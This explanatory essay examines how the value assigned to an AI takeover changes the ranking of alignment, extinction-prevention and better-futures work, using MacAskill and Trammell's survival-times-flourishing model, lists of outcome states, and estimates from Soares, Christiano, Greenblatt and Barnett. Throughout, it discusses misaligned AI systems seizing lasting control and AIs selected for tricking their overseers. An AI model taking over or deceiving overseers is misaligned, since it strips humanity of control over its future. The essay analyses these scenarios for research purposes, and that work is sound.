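# How the value assigned to AI outcomes changes the ranking of survival work and work on a better future

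## The choice between kinds of work, and the scale used to compare them

People who want the long-run future to go well have limited money and staff, so they must choose which of three kinds of work should get the next researcher or the next million dollars. Alignment work lowers the probability of an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share their makers' aims gain lasting control of the future. Non-AI extinction prevention lowers the probability that humans die out from some other cause. Stockpiling protective equipment in case of an engineered pandemic is one example. Trajectory work raises the value of the future by any route other than preventing extinction or takeover. In *Introducing Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) suggests several trajectory projects: keeping power out of the hands of a few people, giving advanced AI good and reflective values as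 well as a willingness to accept correction, and working out who may claim resources in space and what rights digital beings should have.

The ranking of the three depends on the value of outcomes between extinction and the best future. Suppose an alignment grant has 21 chances in 1,000 of averting a takeover, a pandemic grant has 20 chances in 1,000 of averting extinction, and the same human-run future follows if either succeeds. If a takeover leaves nothing of value, the alignment grant ranks higher. If a takeover keeps a tenth of the human-run future's value, averting it saves only nine tenths as much as averting extinction, and the pandemic grant ranks higher.

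In March 2025, effective altruists, who try to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, debated a version of this choice during the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*. The question was whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by raising the value of the futures in which we survive. Alignment work is hard to classify this way because an AI takeover could leave a civilisation of machines, with or without humans. Someone who counts that civilisation as survival has to class most alignment work as work on better futures, while someone who doesn't will class it as survival work.

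### Longtermism and existential catastrophe

Most people who argue about these priorities accept some form of longtermism, the view that our most important choices matter most for their effects on the far future. In *Essays on Longtermism*, Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) give a looser version, in which improving the long-term future is one of today's main moral priorities.

The usual argument for the view relies on expected value, the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. One chance in a million of saving a billion lives has an expected value of a thousand lives. According to Thornley's *Summary* of their paper *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill put the expected number of future lives at a trillion trillion (10^24) or more. They estimate that spending $250 billion on stronger health systems would cut the risk of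 extinction over the next hundred years by about 1 in 2.2 million. That works out to about 200 million extra lives in expectation for every $100, compared with roughly 0.025 lives per $100 for the best programmes that help people now. Greaves and MacAskill think one of the most pressing objections to their view is that it is fanatical to chase tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs. They reply in part that the probabilities may not be small enough for this worry to apply.

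Their argument includes two routes to lasting influence, preventing extinction and guiding the development of superintelligent AI. Some people think nothing is lost if future lives never begin, and others expect the long future to be bad on balance. Neither group has much reason to fear extinction for the sake of future generations, but both have reason to care whether the AI systems that shape the future fill it with bad lives.

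In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) had earlier drawn a practical rule from numbers of this size. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing we do is likely to speed up or slow down the settlement of space by more than years or decades. Reducing the risk of never settling space by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of over 10 million years. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who aim to maximise total wellbeing, could simplify their imperative to "Minimize existential risk!"

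An existential risk is a risk of existential catastrophe, an event that destroys nearly all of the future's potential value, whether or not humans die out. Extinction is the obvious example, but *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives cases of each without the other. Without going extinct, humans could fall back to subsistence after a nuclear war and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, or live on in poor conditions under a permanent worldwide dictatorship. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) adds a case in which a superintelligent AI disempowers humanity and creates a nearly worthless future, but conserves some humans much as we conserve giant pandas.

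Greaves argues that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the species evolves into something else or gives way to beings with as much intelligence and capacity for wellbeing. She allows that the same could be true even if AI that feels nothing takes over and humans then go extinct, provided that the AI goes on to create large numbers of other beings who live well.

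Bostrom later turned the advice to minimise existential risk into a rule of thumb called Maxipok. Under this rule, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, MacAskill and Assadi describe the underlying idea as popular among longtermists, but they reject it. Maxipok distinguishes futures only by whether they avoid existential catastrophe, so people who follow it strictly have no reason to make an OK future better or a catastrophe less complete.

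In practice, people who thought this way grouped AI takeover with extinction. MacAskill describes the prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, which include both human extinction and misaligned takeover. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* likewise treats both a pandemic that kills everyone and a "valueless" superintelligence that disempowers us as failures to survive, and suggests that people often use "existential catastrophe" this way.

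The comparison depends a good deal on which outcomes count as "valueless". A pandemic that kills everyone, with nothing taking our place, leaves no later civilisation to evaluate, but an AI takeover may leave a very large one, whose value depends on what the AI systems do with it. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) acknowledges that, from many perspectives, a takeover is very unlikely to be worth exactly zero. Its two-factor model, which multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future given survival, therefore treats any value within 0.1 percentage points of zero as close enough to zero. A takeover worth even 1% of the best feasible future is well outside that margin.

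### What the numbers mean

On the scale these writers use, 0 stands for extinction with nothing taking our place, and 1 (or 100%) stands for the best feasible future. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile, better than all but about one in ten thousand of the futures we might get. The scale measures the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe, so the pleasures of aliens we never affect do not count.

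Values between 0 and 1 are defined by gambles. A future is worth 0.5 to someone who is indifferent between having it for certain and tossing a coin between the best feasible future and near-term extinction. It is worth 0.1 to someone who is indifferent between it and a gamble with one chance in ten of the best future and nine in ten of extinction. Equal steps on the scale therefore matter equally, so moving the future from 0 to 0.1 is worth exactly as much as moving it from 0.5 to 0.6.

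The same method gives negative values to futures worse than extinction, such as one in which vast numbers of beings live in misery. If a future has a value of −0.5, a gamble with a two-thirds chance of that future and a one-third chance of the best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction. Values can fall below −1, because a bad enough future could be further below zero than the best one is above it.

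A future's value as a fraction of another future's value is easy to confuse with its value on the scale. In the example of the two grants, the takeover kept a tenth of the human-run future's value. If the human-run future were worth 0.1 on the scale, the takeover would be worth 0.01, not 0.1.

A low number can also make a future sound worse than it would be. Fin Moorhouse made this point in April 2026, while answering readers' questions during Tremlett's *Better Futures Highlight Week* (2026) on the EA Forum. He wrote that a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one sounds barren, but that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of what is possible, and its joy and discovery would be entirely real. A future worth 1% of the best one could therefore be far better than anything people have known.

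MacAskill's chart of the scale puts both the present day and what he calls common-sense utopia near the bottom. Common-sense utopia is a world of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people, free to live almost as they like, with war over and nature restored. It might rank so low partly because of its size. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that a galaxy of flourishing societies could contain billions of times as much value as a single society that never leaves the solar system.

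Whether common-sense utopia should be valued as low as 0.01 is a moral question that the definition of the scale does not answer. Anyone who gives it that value has to prefer a 2% chance of the best feasible future, with a 98% chance of extinction, to having common-sense utopia for certain. MacAskill and Assadi say that, by their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that it is not intuitively obvious that wonderful futures fall far short of the best, though they conclude that this is probably true. A reader who finds these gambles absurd should assign higher values to modest but happy futures, and will then see less to gain from trajectory work that aims beyond them.

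### The outcome states

The comparison of the three kinds of work uses five outcome states:

- Non-AI extinction: humans die out from a cause other than AI. The value is 0 if nothing takes our place.
- AI takeover: AI systems that do not share their makers' aims gain lasting control of the future, whether or not humans survive.
- Narrow human control: one person or a small group gains lasting control of the future with the help of AI.
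- Flawed alignment: AI does what broad human institutions want, but those aims fall well short of the best.
- Near-best future: the outcome captures most of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill set the bar at 90%.

Each of these covers many possible futures, so its state value is the expected value of the long-run future once the world has reached that state. This average may not describe any single likely outcome. Under narrow human control, for example, a permanent dictator could make the future anything from maximally bad to maximally good, as MacAskill and Assadi point out. If someone thinks, purely for illustration, that such a regime has a 20% chance of leading to a future worth 0.9, a 60% chance of one worth 0 and a 20% chance of one worth −0.4, the state value is 0.1. Work that moved one percentage point of probability from the worst of these futures to the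 best would also be trajectory work, because it would raise the state value by 0.013 without making the dictatorship any less likely.

### Why people use numbers they cannot measure

State values are subjective judgments, because nobody can measure them and there are no past AI takeovers from which to estimate them. Each value combines a forecast of what the people or AI systems in control would do with a moral view of how good the result would be, so two people who agree on the forecast can still assign very different values.

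The probabilities are not much firmer. Forethought cites a survey of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, that put the risk of extinction at 1%, and the forecasting site Metaculus, which put it at about 4%. The philosopher Toby Ord's figure for this century is 16%, but the gap is partly because he was estimating total existential risk rather than extinction alone. Greaves distinguishes a person's actual degrees of belief from evidential probabilities, which are the degrees of belief the available evidence supports. Someone can think the evidence supports a definite answer and still admit that people are bad at finding it.

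The argument for writing the numbers down anyway is that an unstated value still affects the decision. A funder who treats takeover and extinction as equally bad has given takeover a value of zero without having to defend it. Once the zero is on paper, other people can dispute it and work out how much it would have to change to alter the ranking. With the two grants above, the alignment grant stays ahead only if a takeover keeps less than 1/21 (just under 5%) of the value of a human-run future. Two people who put that share at 10% and 30% should therefore both fund the other grant, despite their disagreement.

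## From two factors to a list of outcome states

In Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell derive the two-factor model, which multiplies the chance of survival by the value of the future given survival. Each step of the derivation leaves something out, and the last step causes problems if an AI takeover is worth more than zero.

### Deriving the two-factor model

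Write EV for expected value. MacAskill and Trammell first divide the expected value of an action at the year 2100:

EV = EV(near-term) + EV(future)

Adding the parts in this way assumes that value is roughly separable over time, meaning that the value of one period doesn't depend on what happened in another. Anyone who thinks a golden age is worth more because it follows centuries of struggle would reject this assumption. If longtermism is true, the near-term part can then be dropped, because the best available action has to be close to the best in its effects after 2100.

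The next step divides the future by whether we survive this century. At this stage, "survive" means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock us into a future worth exactly zero. With P for probability and a vertical bar for "given that we",

EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future | survive) + P(do not survive) × EV(future | do not survive)

Everything after the plus sign is zero by definition, so it disappears.

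A civilisation that gets through this century could still die out later. MacAskill and Trammell therefore split survival again, into this century and something like the next billion years (surviving forever is probably impossible). If nearly all expected value lies in the very distant future, a civilisation that reaches 2100 and dies out in 2400 adds almost nothing, and they drop that case too. Three factors remain:

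EV(future) ≈ P(survive this century) × P(survive later | survive this century) × EV(future | survive both periods)

To remove the middle factor, they assume that our chance of surviving the later period is the same whichever option we choose now. Dividing the value of every option by the same positive number doesn't change their order. For example, if the chance of surviving the later period is one half, leaving it out doubles the calculated value of every option.

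They admit that the assumption isn't strictly true. In the footnotes to the version that MacAskill (2026) reposted in *Supplement*, they argue that relaxing it would strengthen their case, partly because work on survival in later centuries looks more like trajectory work than like preventing a catastrophe this century.

Up to this point, only a future worth exactly zero has counted as a failure to survive. That definition would put almost all current longtermist work on the side of improving futures in which we survive, since few of the catastrophes people worry about are worth precisely nothing. The last step therefore widens zero to the band described earlier, from −0.001 to 0.001, and survival now means that nothing has happened by 2100 to essentially guarantee a future inside it. MacAskill and Trammell call the probability of survival in this sense Surviving, or S, and the expected value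 of the future given survival Flourishing, or F:

EV(future) ≈ S × F

They also assume that F is positive, because otherwise raising S would do harm.

Treating near-worthless futures as worth zero loses very little accuracy. Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so their product is 0.08. The near-worthless futures have a total probability of 20% and are worth at most 0.001 each, so ignoring them leaves out at most 0.0002, or 0.25% of the total.

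The product is also a reason not to judge projects by S alone. Starting from the same 80% and 10%, a project that raises S to 81% brings the product to 0.081. A project that raises S only to 80.5% but also raises F to 10.2% brings it to about 0.0821. MacAskill and Trammell argue more generally that, among many options, the one that raises S most is very unlikely to be the one that raises the product most.

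### How much larger the flourishing problem is

When S is 80% and F is 10%, the value of the future is 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.080. Adding one percentage point to S raises this value by 0.001 (0.81 × 0.10 = 0.081), while adding one to F raises it by 0.008 (0.80 × 0.11 = 0.088). A point of F is therefore worth 8 times as much as a point of S. In general, this ratio is S divided by F.

MacAskill and Trammell prefer to compare equal proportional cuts in the two shortfalls, following the way the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt formalised the scale of a problem. S falls short of its ceiling by 20 percentage points, so a 1% cut in that shortfall raises S by 0.2 points and adds 0.0002 to the value of the future. F falls short by 90 points, so a 1% cut raises it by 0.9 points and adds 0.0072, which is 36 times as much. The ratio grows from 8 to 36 because the step in F is now 4.5 times the size of the step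 in S.

The ratio of 36 also holds for solving each problem completely. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) calculates that eliminating the risk of not surviving would gain 2% of the value of the best feasible future, while eliminating the loss from not flourishing would gain 72%. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

The table adds the three pairs of estimates that MacAskill and Trammell use to mark out what they consider a reasonable range.

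| S | F | Worth of a point of F relative to a point of S | Gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of S | Gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of F | Ratio of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 8 | 0.0002 | 0.0072 | 36 |
| 65% | 50% | 1.3 | 0.00175 | 0.00325 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.000025 | 0.009025 | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 0.000001 | 0.009801 | 9,801 |

The published table misprints the two gains in the last row as 0.0001 and 0.9801, which are the gains from solving each problem completely. The ratio of 9,801 is correct.

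These ratios become so large because two sets of odds multiply. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so an S of 99% gives odds of 99 to 1. Treating F the same way gives 1 to 99 when F is 1%. Dividing the odds of S by the odds of F gives 99 × 99, or 9,801. The ratio exceeds 1 whenever S is higher than F, so someone who gives us only a 30% chance of surviving, but expects a future worth 10% if we do, still gets a ratio of just under 4. Survival is the larger problem only when F is higher than S. With S at 30% and F at 80%, for example, it is about nine times larger.

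MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the upper part of their range and settle on a ratio of roughly 100. MacAskill adds that, for anyone who takes the extreme ratios seriously, the expected ratio may be higher than the median. That is true, but a person maximising expected value should compare the expected gains rather than average the ratios. Suppose someone thinks the first and last rows of the table are equally likely to be right. The average of 36 and 9,801 is about 4,900, but the expected gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of F is only about 85 times the expected gain from a 1% cut in the shortfall of S. The two figures differ so much because the gain from S is tiny in the row where the ratio is 9,801.

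All these figures measure the size of a problem but not how much effort it would take to make progress on it. MacAskill and Trammell think that Flourishing is more neglected but harder to improve, and that these two differences roughly cancel out.

### The survival threshold and AI takeover

A takeover worth 1% of the best feasible future lies outside the band, so it counts as survival under the model's definitions, and preventing it is work on F. If the same takeover were worth 0.05%, preventing it would be work on S. Two alignment researchers who do identical jobs and agree that a takeover would be terrible could therefore fall into different categories because one values it at 0.2% and the other at 0.05%.

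A takeover can even move from survival to non-survival while its own value stays the same, because the top of the scale depends on how good a person expects the best futures to be. Suppose someone values a takeover at 0.0015 and then comes to believe that the best futures would be twice as good as they had thought. The takeover's value as a share of the best falls to 0.00075, which puts it below the cut-off for survival. The cut-off also varies. In the research agenda within *Better Futures*, MacAskill counts a future as close to zero if it achieves under 1% of possible value, which is ten times the cut-off he and Trammell use.

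"Survival" also includes futures with astronomical amounts of suffering, because their value, though negative, is far from zero. Such futures lower F, and the risk of them can make F negative. The formula then implies that raising the chance of "survival" makes things worse.

MacAskill and Trammell acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote that MacAskill reposted. They say their division can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and some human coups count as not surviving while others only reduce F. They couldn't find a better division, and this one at least counts the standard takeover scenarios, in which essentially all value is lost, as failures to survive.

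They considered dividing futures by whether humans stay in control, but rejected this partly because the line is blurry. For example, a president who signs whatever an AI adviser drafts is formally in charge, and so is a parliament that could overrule its AI civil service but never does. They also objected that the formula S × F works only if the futures it leaves out are worth roughly nothing, which they do not believe is true of a future outside human control. They think some people should work to improve those futures, which would be pointless if the value were fixed at zero.

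Takeover is arguably also a question of quality from the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill points out that AI systems that disempower or kill humanity will probably go on to build a growing civilisation of their own. Takeover then changes which civilisation exists rather than whether one does, so to call it bad for the long term, we have to judge that the AI civilisation would be worse than the human one. MacAskill compares this with judging whether American or Chinese dominance of the world would lead to a better future.

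MacAskill uses the comparison to challenge people who prioritise alignment even though they think only extinction has predictable long-run effects. They could answer that human-run futures resemble one another far more than they resemble AI-run ones. MacAskill replies that human-run futures probably vary enormously in value too, so a lot might depend on which one we get. Someone could accept this and still find it easier to predict that an AI civilisation would be worse than to predict which superpower would do better.

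### What the labels did to a real debate

The EA Forum's debate on existential choices shows how much a definition can change people's answers. Tremlett (2025), in *Announcing*, worded the question in terms of "our" extinction and defined "our" in a footnote as all intelligent life originating on Earth, because digital minds may hold most of the value in the futures we expect.

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Fin Moorhouse noted that this definition counts surviving AI systems as survivors. He struggled to imagine an AI catastrophe that left no working AI, so he put the chance of extinction this century at much less than 1%, which limits how large the extinction problem can be. He also suspected that most work on existential risk was not aimed at extinction in this sense.

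Tremlett answered that the definition should have mentioned sentience or moral value. He had meant extinction to include a world with no humans and many unconscious AI systems, which he regarded as one of the main ways extinction could happen. Greg Colbourn, a donor who supports a global moratorium on advanced AI, thought AI successors would probably be neither alive nor morally important. He put the risk of extinction this century at about 90% unless the world enforces a moratorium.

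Even if Moorhouse and Colbourn agreed on how likely a takeover is, they would still have given very different answers, because Colbourn counts a takeover that leaves unconscious machines running the world as extinction, while it is survival under the wording Moorhouse was applying. Tyler John, a grantmaker on the panel, suggested choosing instead between making sure that humans have final control over AI and making sure that they do good things with that control. He called his proposal far from perfect, and it has the blurry line that MacAskill and Trammell wanted to avoid.

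### Giving each state a probability and a value

The way out is to stop forcing every future into one of two categories. We can list the outcome states, give each a probability *p* and a state value *v*, multiply each pair and add up the results:

EV(future) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + ...

The two-factor model is the special case with two states, one of which is worth zero. With a longer list, people can estimate how likely a takeover is and how good or bad it would be without having to decide whether it counts as survival.

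The next table assigns illustrative numbers, not estimates, to the five states introduced earlier. The three states in which humans keep control add up to 80% and have an average value of 0.10, to match the S and F used above.

| Outcome state | Probability | State value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-AI extinction | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| AI takeover | 18% | 0.01 | 0.0018 |
| Narrow human control | 20% | 0.025 | 0.0050 |
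| Flawed alignment | 55% | 0.05 | 0.0275 |
| Near-best future | 5% | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0818 |

Although F is 10%, no state on the list is worth close to 10%, and more than half of the total comes from a near-best future that has a one-in-twenty chance of happening.

If takeover counts as a failure to survive, S is 80% and F is 10%. If it counts as survival, as it must under the 0.1-point threshold when a takeover is worth 0.01, S rises to 98% and F falls to about 8.35%, because the average now includes the takeover. The two-factor formula then puts the ratio of the flourishing problem to the survival problem at about 538, up from 36 under the first label. Most of the increase comes from the survival problem shrinking to the 2% chance of non-AI extinction.

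Yet the value of alignment work has not changed. Suppose a project lowers the probability of takeover from 18% to 17%, and the three human-run states gain that percentage point in proportion to their existing probabilities. The project moves one percentage point of probability from a state worth 0.01 to states worth 0.10 on average, so its value is 0.01 × (0.10 − 0.01) = 0.0009.

When takeover counts as failure, the project raises S from 80% to 81% and leaves F unchanged. That adds 0.001 to S × F, or 0.0009 after subtracting the 0.0001 of value the takeover would have had. When takeover counts as survival, S stays at 98% and F rises from about 8.35% to 8.44%, which also adds 0.0009. Changing the definition therefore reclassifies the project from pure survival work to pure flourishing work without changing its value.

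The same holds for any state and any action. S is the sum of the probabilities of whichever states we call survival, and F is the average value of those states, so S × F is the part of the total that they contribute. Relabelling a state moves its *p* × *v* from one part of the sum to the other. An action is worth the change it makes to the whole sum, which doesn't depend on the labels.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi divide an action's value into existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe, and trajectory impact, which comes from changing the value of the future if there is no catastrophe. This division depends on which outcomes are labelled catastrophes. If takeover counts as survival, the alignment project above has a trajectory impact of 0.0009 and no existential impact. If takeover counts as catastrophe, all of the benefit is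 existential, and their formula slightly overstates it, at 0.001, because it treats catastrophes as worth nothing. A funder who cares about total impact can ignore the difference, but a strict follower of Maxipok would see a reason to support the project only if takeover counts as catastrophe.

Labels can also mislead when people compare the sizes of problems. In a passage about alien civilisations, MacAskill and Trammell note that their definitions would class some worthless AI takeovers as survival. They say they don't mean to win the argument for Flourishing by reclassifying work against takeover, and they suggest moving the zero point of the scale for that comparison. With a list of states, a funder can compare the alignment project directly with a project on, say, the rights of digital beings, without deciding which problem each project belongs to.

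### A coarse list and a finer one

The five states mostly describe who or what ends up in charge. In 2022, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published a finer list of seven bins that sorts futures almost entirely by how good they are. They measured the bins against the part of the universe we could in principle reach before meeting the cosmic horizon or an alien civilisation's defended borders.

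- Strong Utopia: the future achieves at least 95% of its potential value.
- Weak Utopia: more than 5% is lost, but the outcome is at least as good as filling our reachable universe with splendid civilisations of ordinary human minds, whose lives have more protection and more meaning than ours and much less pointless misfortune.
- Pretty Good: worse than that, but at least as good as filling the reachable universe with lives like that of a typical, fairly happy person in 2022.
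- Conscious Meh: worse than Pretty Good but no worse than an empty universe, with a great deal of conscious experience.
- Unconscious Meh: in the same range of value, but with little or no conscious experience, as when AI turns everything into tiny molecular squiggles.
- Weak Dystopia: worse than an empty universe, but short of the worst possible.
- Strong Dystopia: about as bad as physics allows.

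Two of the seven bins have negative value. The five-state list includes such futures only in its averages, and the two-factor model counts them as survival. Strong Utopia, the top bin, is close to the near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill also define a "mostly-great" future, which achieves at least 50% of the value of the best feasible one. That 50% line could divide the broad range of flawed human futures.

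Apart from Strong Utopia and the line at zero, the boundaries of the bins are imagined worlds rather than numbers, and people will value those worlds differently. For example, someone who thinks value grows in proportion to the number of good lives would consider common-sense utopia, the happy society of a hundred billion people described earlier, far worse than a universe full of fairly happy people, and would place it in Conscious Meh. It might count as Weak Utopia for someone who thinks size adds little once everyone is thriving.

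The bins also don't separate kinds of work well. If a pandemic kills everyone and nothing takes our place, the universe contains little or no conscious experience and is worth the same as an empty one. That outcome belongs in Unconscious Meh, together with the AI that makes squiggles. The two outcomes are equally bad on this scale, but a stockpile of protective equipment prevents the first and alignment research prevents the second. A funder choosing between those projects needs to know the probability of each outcome.

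Soares and Bensinger dealt with this by crossing their bins with four scenarios: humans with well-aimed superintelligent AI, humans who never develop it, an alien species that arrives with its own, and a misaligned AI built by us. Soares then gave his odds for each bin in each scenario. The same method works for the five states, which describe what the work can change. The bins help determine how much each state is worth.

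For example, suppose someone thinks that an AI takeover has a 94% chance of leading to Unconscious Meh, worth 0, a 4% chance of Pretty Good, which they value at 0.3, and a 2% chance of a Weak Dystopia, worth −0.1. The state value is 0.012 − 0.002, or 0.01, the figure in the table of states. Now suppose a second person accepts these probabilities but thinks that ordinary happy human lives are a very inefficient use of a universe, and so values Pretty Good at only 0.02. The state value becomes −0.0012, which makes takeover slightly worse than extinction. If these two people compared only their state values, they could not tell that they agree about what the AI would do and disagree only about ethics.

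With seven bins in each of four scenarios, the more detailed model needs 28 probabilities as well as a value for each bin, while the two-factor model needs only two numbers in total.

### Choosing the states

The sum is correct only if every future belongs to exactly one state. The five states can overlap, because four of them are defined by who is in charge or by what ended humanity, while the near-best future is defined by its value. If a benevolent dictator produced a future worth 0.95, that future would belong to both narrow human control and the near-best state, and counting it twice would inflate the total. The simplest rule is to decide first who has lasting control, and to reserve the near-best state for futures under broad human control that reach the 90% bar. Broadly controlled futures below the bar, including those worth 0.6 or 0.8, count as flawed alignment. The dictator's future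 counts as narrow human control and raises the state value of that category.

The list also needs a rule about timing. If a small group seizes power in 2060 and loses it to its own AI systems in 2070, the outcome counts as an AI takeover because the group's control did not last.

Some futures have no obvious place in the list. In one example from Greaves, humans survive a nuclear war but live at subsistence level forever. This future could have its own state, but if its value is close to zero and the work that prevents it is much the same as the work that prevents extinction by war, grouping it with non-AI extinction changes very little.

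A good list also separates futures only where they differ in value, because merging two states of equal value cannot change the expected value of any action. Whether to split AI takeover into cases where all humans die and cases where some survive therefore depends on what a person values. The two cases differ greatly for someone who gives special weight to people alive today. But someone who cares mostly about what happens across billions of galaxies may give so little weight to a few million survivors that a single state is enough.

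Even when outcomes within a state differ in value, splitting the state helps only if some project can change their relative probabilities. Suppose the 18% chance of takeover in the example consists of a 12% chance of a takeover worth 0 and a 6% chance of one worth 0.03. The average value is still 0.01, and a single takeover state gives the right answer for a project that reduces both probabilities in proportion. Splitting the state helps if another project could give AI systems better values in case they take over. Moving one percentage point from the worthless takeovers to the better ones gains 0.0003. The shorter list can also represent this gain if someone remembers to raise the value of the takeover state from 0.01 to about 0.0117.

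There is no point in listing an outcome that nobody can make more or less likely, even if it is useful to imagine. Soares and Bensinger consider the scenario in which humans never develop superintelligence to be one of these. They think it so unrealistic that they imagine we live in a simulation whose operators keep blocking the technology. They use the scenario to explain why giving up superintelligence forever would be a mistake. Someone who thinks a permanent global ban is achievable would have to include it in the list.

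## What an AI takeover is worth

The running example uses a value of 0.01 for an AI takeover, a tenth of the average for futures that humans control. Published guesses range from below zero to roughly the value of a future under human control. The people making these guesses disagree about what the AI would want, whether anything in its civilisation would be conscious, and how much good comes about when nobody is aiming for it.

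In 2018 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked when an unaligned AI would be morally valuable. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather hand it the world than take a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as an aligned AI. Christiano thought some unaligned systems would meet this standard. His example, which he admitted was implausible, was to rerun evolution in a simulation until a civilisation appeared, then let its members out only if a test showed they would do the same for simulated strangers. They would come from much the same range of possible civilisations as we do, so it is hard to see why their future would be worth far less than ours.

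Christiano said that, if forced to guess, he would expect an unaligned AI flourishing on its own terms to recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align it, but that more thought could move his figure to 0% or above 90%. People who expect to be happy with whatever AI wants tend to compare it to a child. Christiano thought it might just as easily resemble a company, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the galaxies maximising some analogue of profit. He also separated whether an AI deserves compassion from whether it would do anything good with the resources of space, because an AI could be capable of suffering and still want nothing of value.

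### Which AI to value

A state value covers only futures in which the state has come about, so the value of an AI takeover depends on what an AI that has taken over would be like. That AI may be very different from a typical one.

Suppose developers are equally likely to build a system with fairly good values, whose rule would be worth 0.08, and one with bad values, whose rule would be worth 0.005. The average of these two values is 0.0425. Now suppose the good system has a 2% chance of taking over and the bad one a 34% chance. The overall chance of takeover is 18%, as in the running example, but the bad system carries out 17 out of every 18 takeovers, so the state value is only about 0.009.

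Praise for existing models doesn't carry over directly to the value of an AI takeover. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher describes the choice between the idealised values of Claude 3 Opus, an older model and the researcher's favourite, and those of a median human as a close call. Someone could agree and still assign almost no value to takeover, because systems like Claude 3 Opus may rarely be the ones that seize power.

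Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI under control, reasons that if an AI has seized power, humans have evidently failed to give it values that would have stopped it. He asks people to picture a system that spends the equivalent of 100 million years predicting mostly low-quality text and is then selected for tricking its overseers and pursuing reward ruthlessly. He thinks this is somewhat worse than the middling case.

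Matthew Barnett, a researcher who opposes pausing AI development, doubts that a takeover would reveal so much, because humans also mislead each other about their motives and evolved aliens presumably would too. He also finds the word "takeover" vague, and asks whether Europe took over the world in the age of empire. Greenblatt uses it to mean something like an autonomous coup by AI systems, which he put at about 25% likely.

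The inference is weaker if takeover is defined more broadly. AI systems might also gain lasting control through decades of voluntary delegation. Some could do so without deceiving anyone, and their values could be fairly mild. Anyone who counts such cases as takeovers should assign takeover a higher probability and probably a higher value.

### Near zero

The clearest numbers for the view that takeover is a total loss are the odds Soares gives for the seven bins in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022). The table shows these odds as rounded percentages, with a dash for any chance above zero but below 0.5%. It omits Strong Dystopia, which would have a dash in every scenario.

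| Scenario | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans with aligned superintelligence | about 100% | – | – | – | – | – |
| Humans without superintelligence | 3% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 42% | 3% |
| Aliens with superintelligence | 1% | 1% | 43% | 22% | 27% | 5% |
| Misaligned AI built by humans | – | – | – | 10% | 90% | – |

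Humans without superintelligence do badly in Soares's estimates mainly because he gives them an 80% chance of losing their part of the universe to aliens or an alien-built AI. If humans build a misaligned AI, he considers a future with almost no conscious experience nine times as likely as one with a lot of conscious experience but little value. He calls all these numbers rough and off-the-cuff.

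The odds don't quite make a takeover worthless. If the upper limit of Conscious Meh is worth 0.3, the value given to Pretty Good in the earlier example, a 10% chance of Conscious Meh adds between 0 and 0.03 to the value of a takeover. Even 0.03 is tiny beside the 0.95 or more that Soares expects from aligned superintelligence, but it is nearly a third of the value of human-run futures in the running example. Someone who agrees with Soares about AI but is much more pessimistic about human-run futures could therefore value a takeover at a substantial fraction of a human-run future.

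Soares expects so little experience mainly because he thinks human consciousness is an accident of our evolutionary history. To illustrate how power could exist without experience, he imagines a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless paperclips end up filling it. The machine never plans or feels anything, yet the surviving timeline looks as if a determined agent had overcome every obstacle. He is about 90% confident that, among hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious. He allows that if consciousness turned out to be a very common by-product of intelligence, misaligned AI would lead to good outcomes more often.

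Barnett replies that consciousness seems to have evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago, and many people believe that both animals are conscious. Several leading theories also explain consciousness by the way a mind processes information, which an AI could share. None of this will persuade someone who regards intelligence as only the ability to steer towards goals, because consciousness may have evolved alongside that ability in octopuses without being necessary for it. But the time machine example shows only that power without experience is possible. It provides little evidence about how often systems that learn from human writing would have one without the other.

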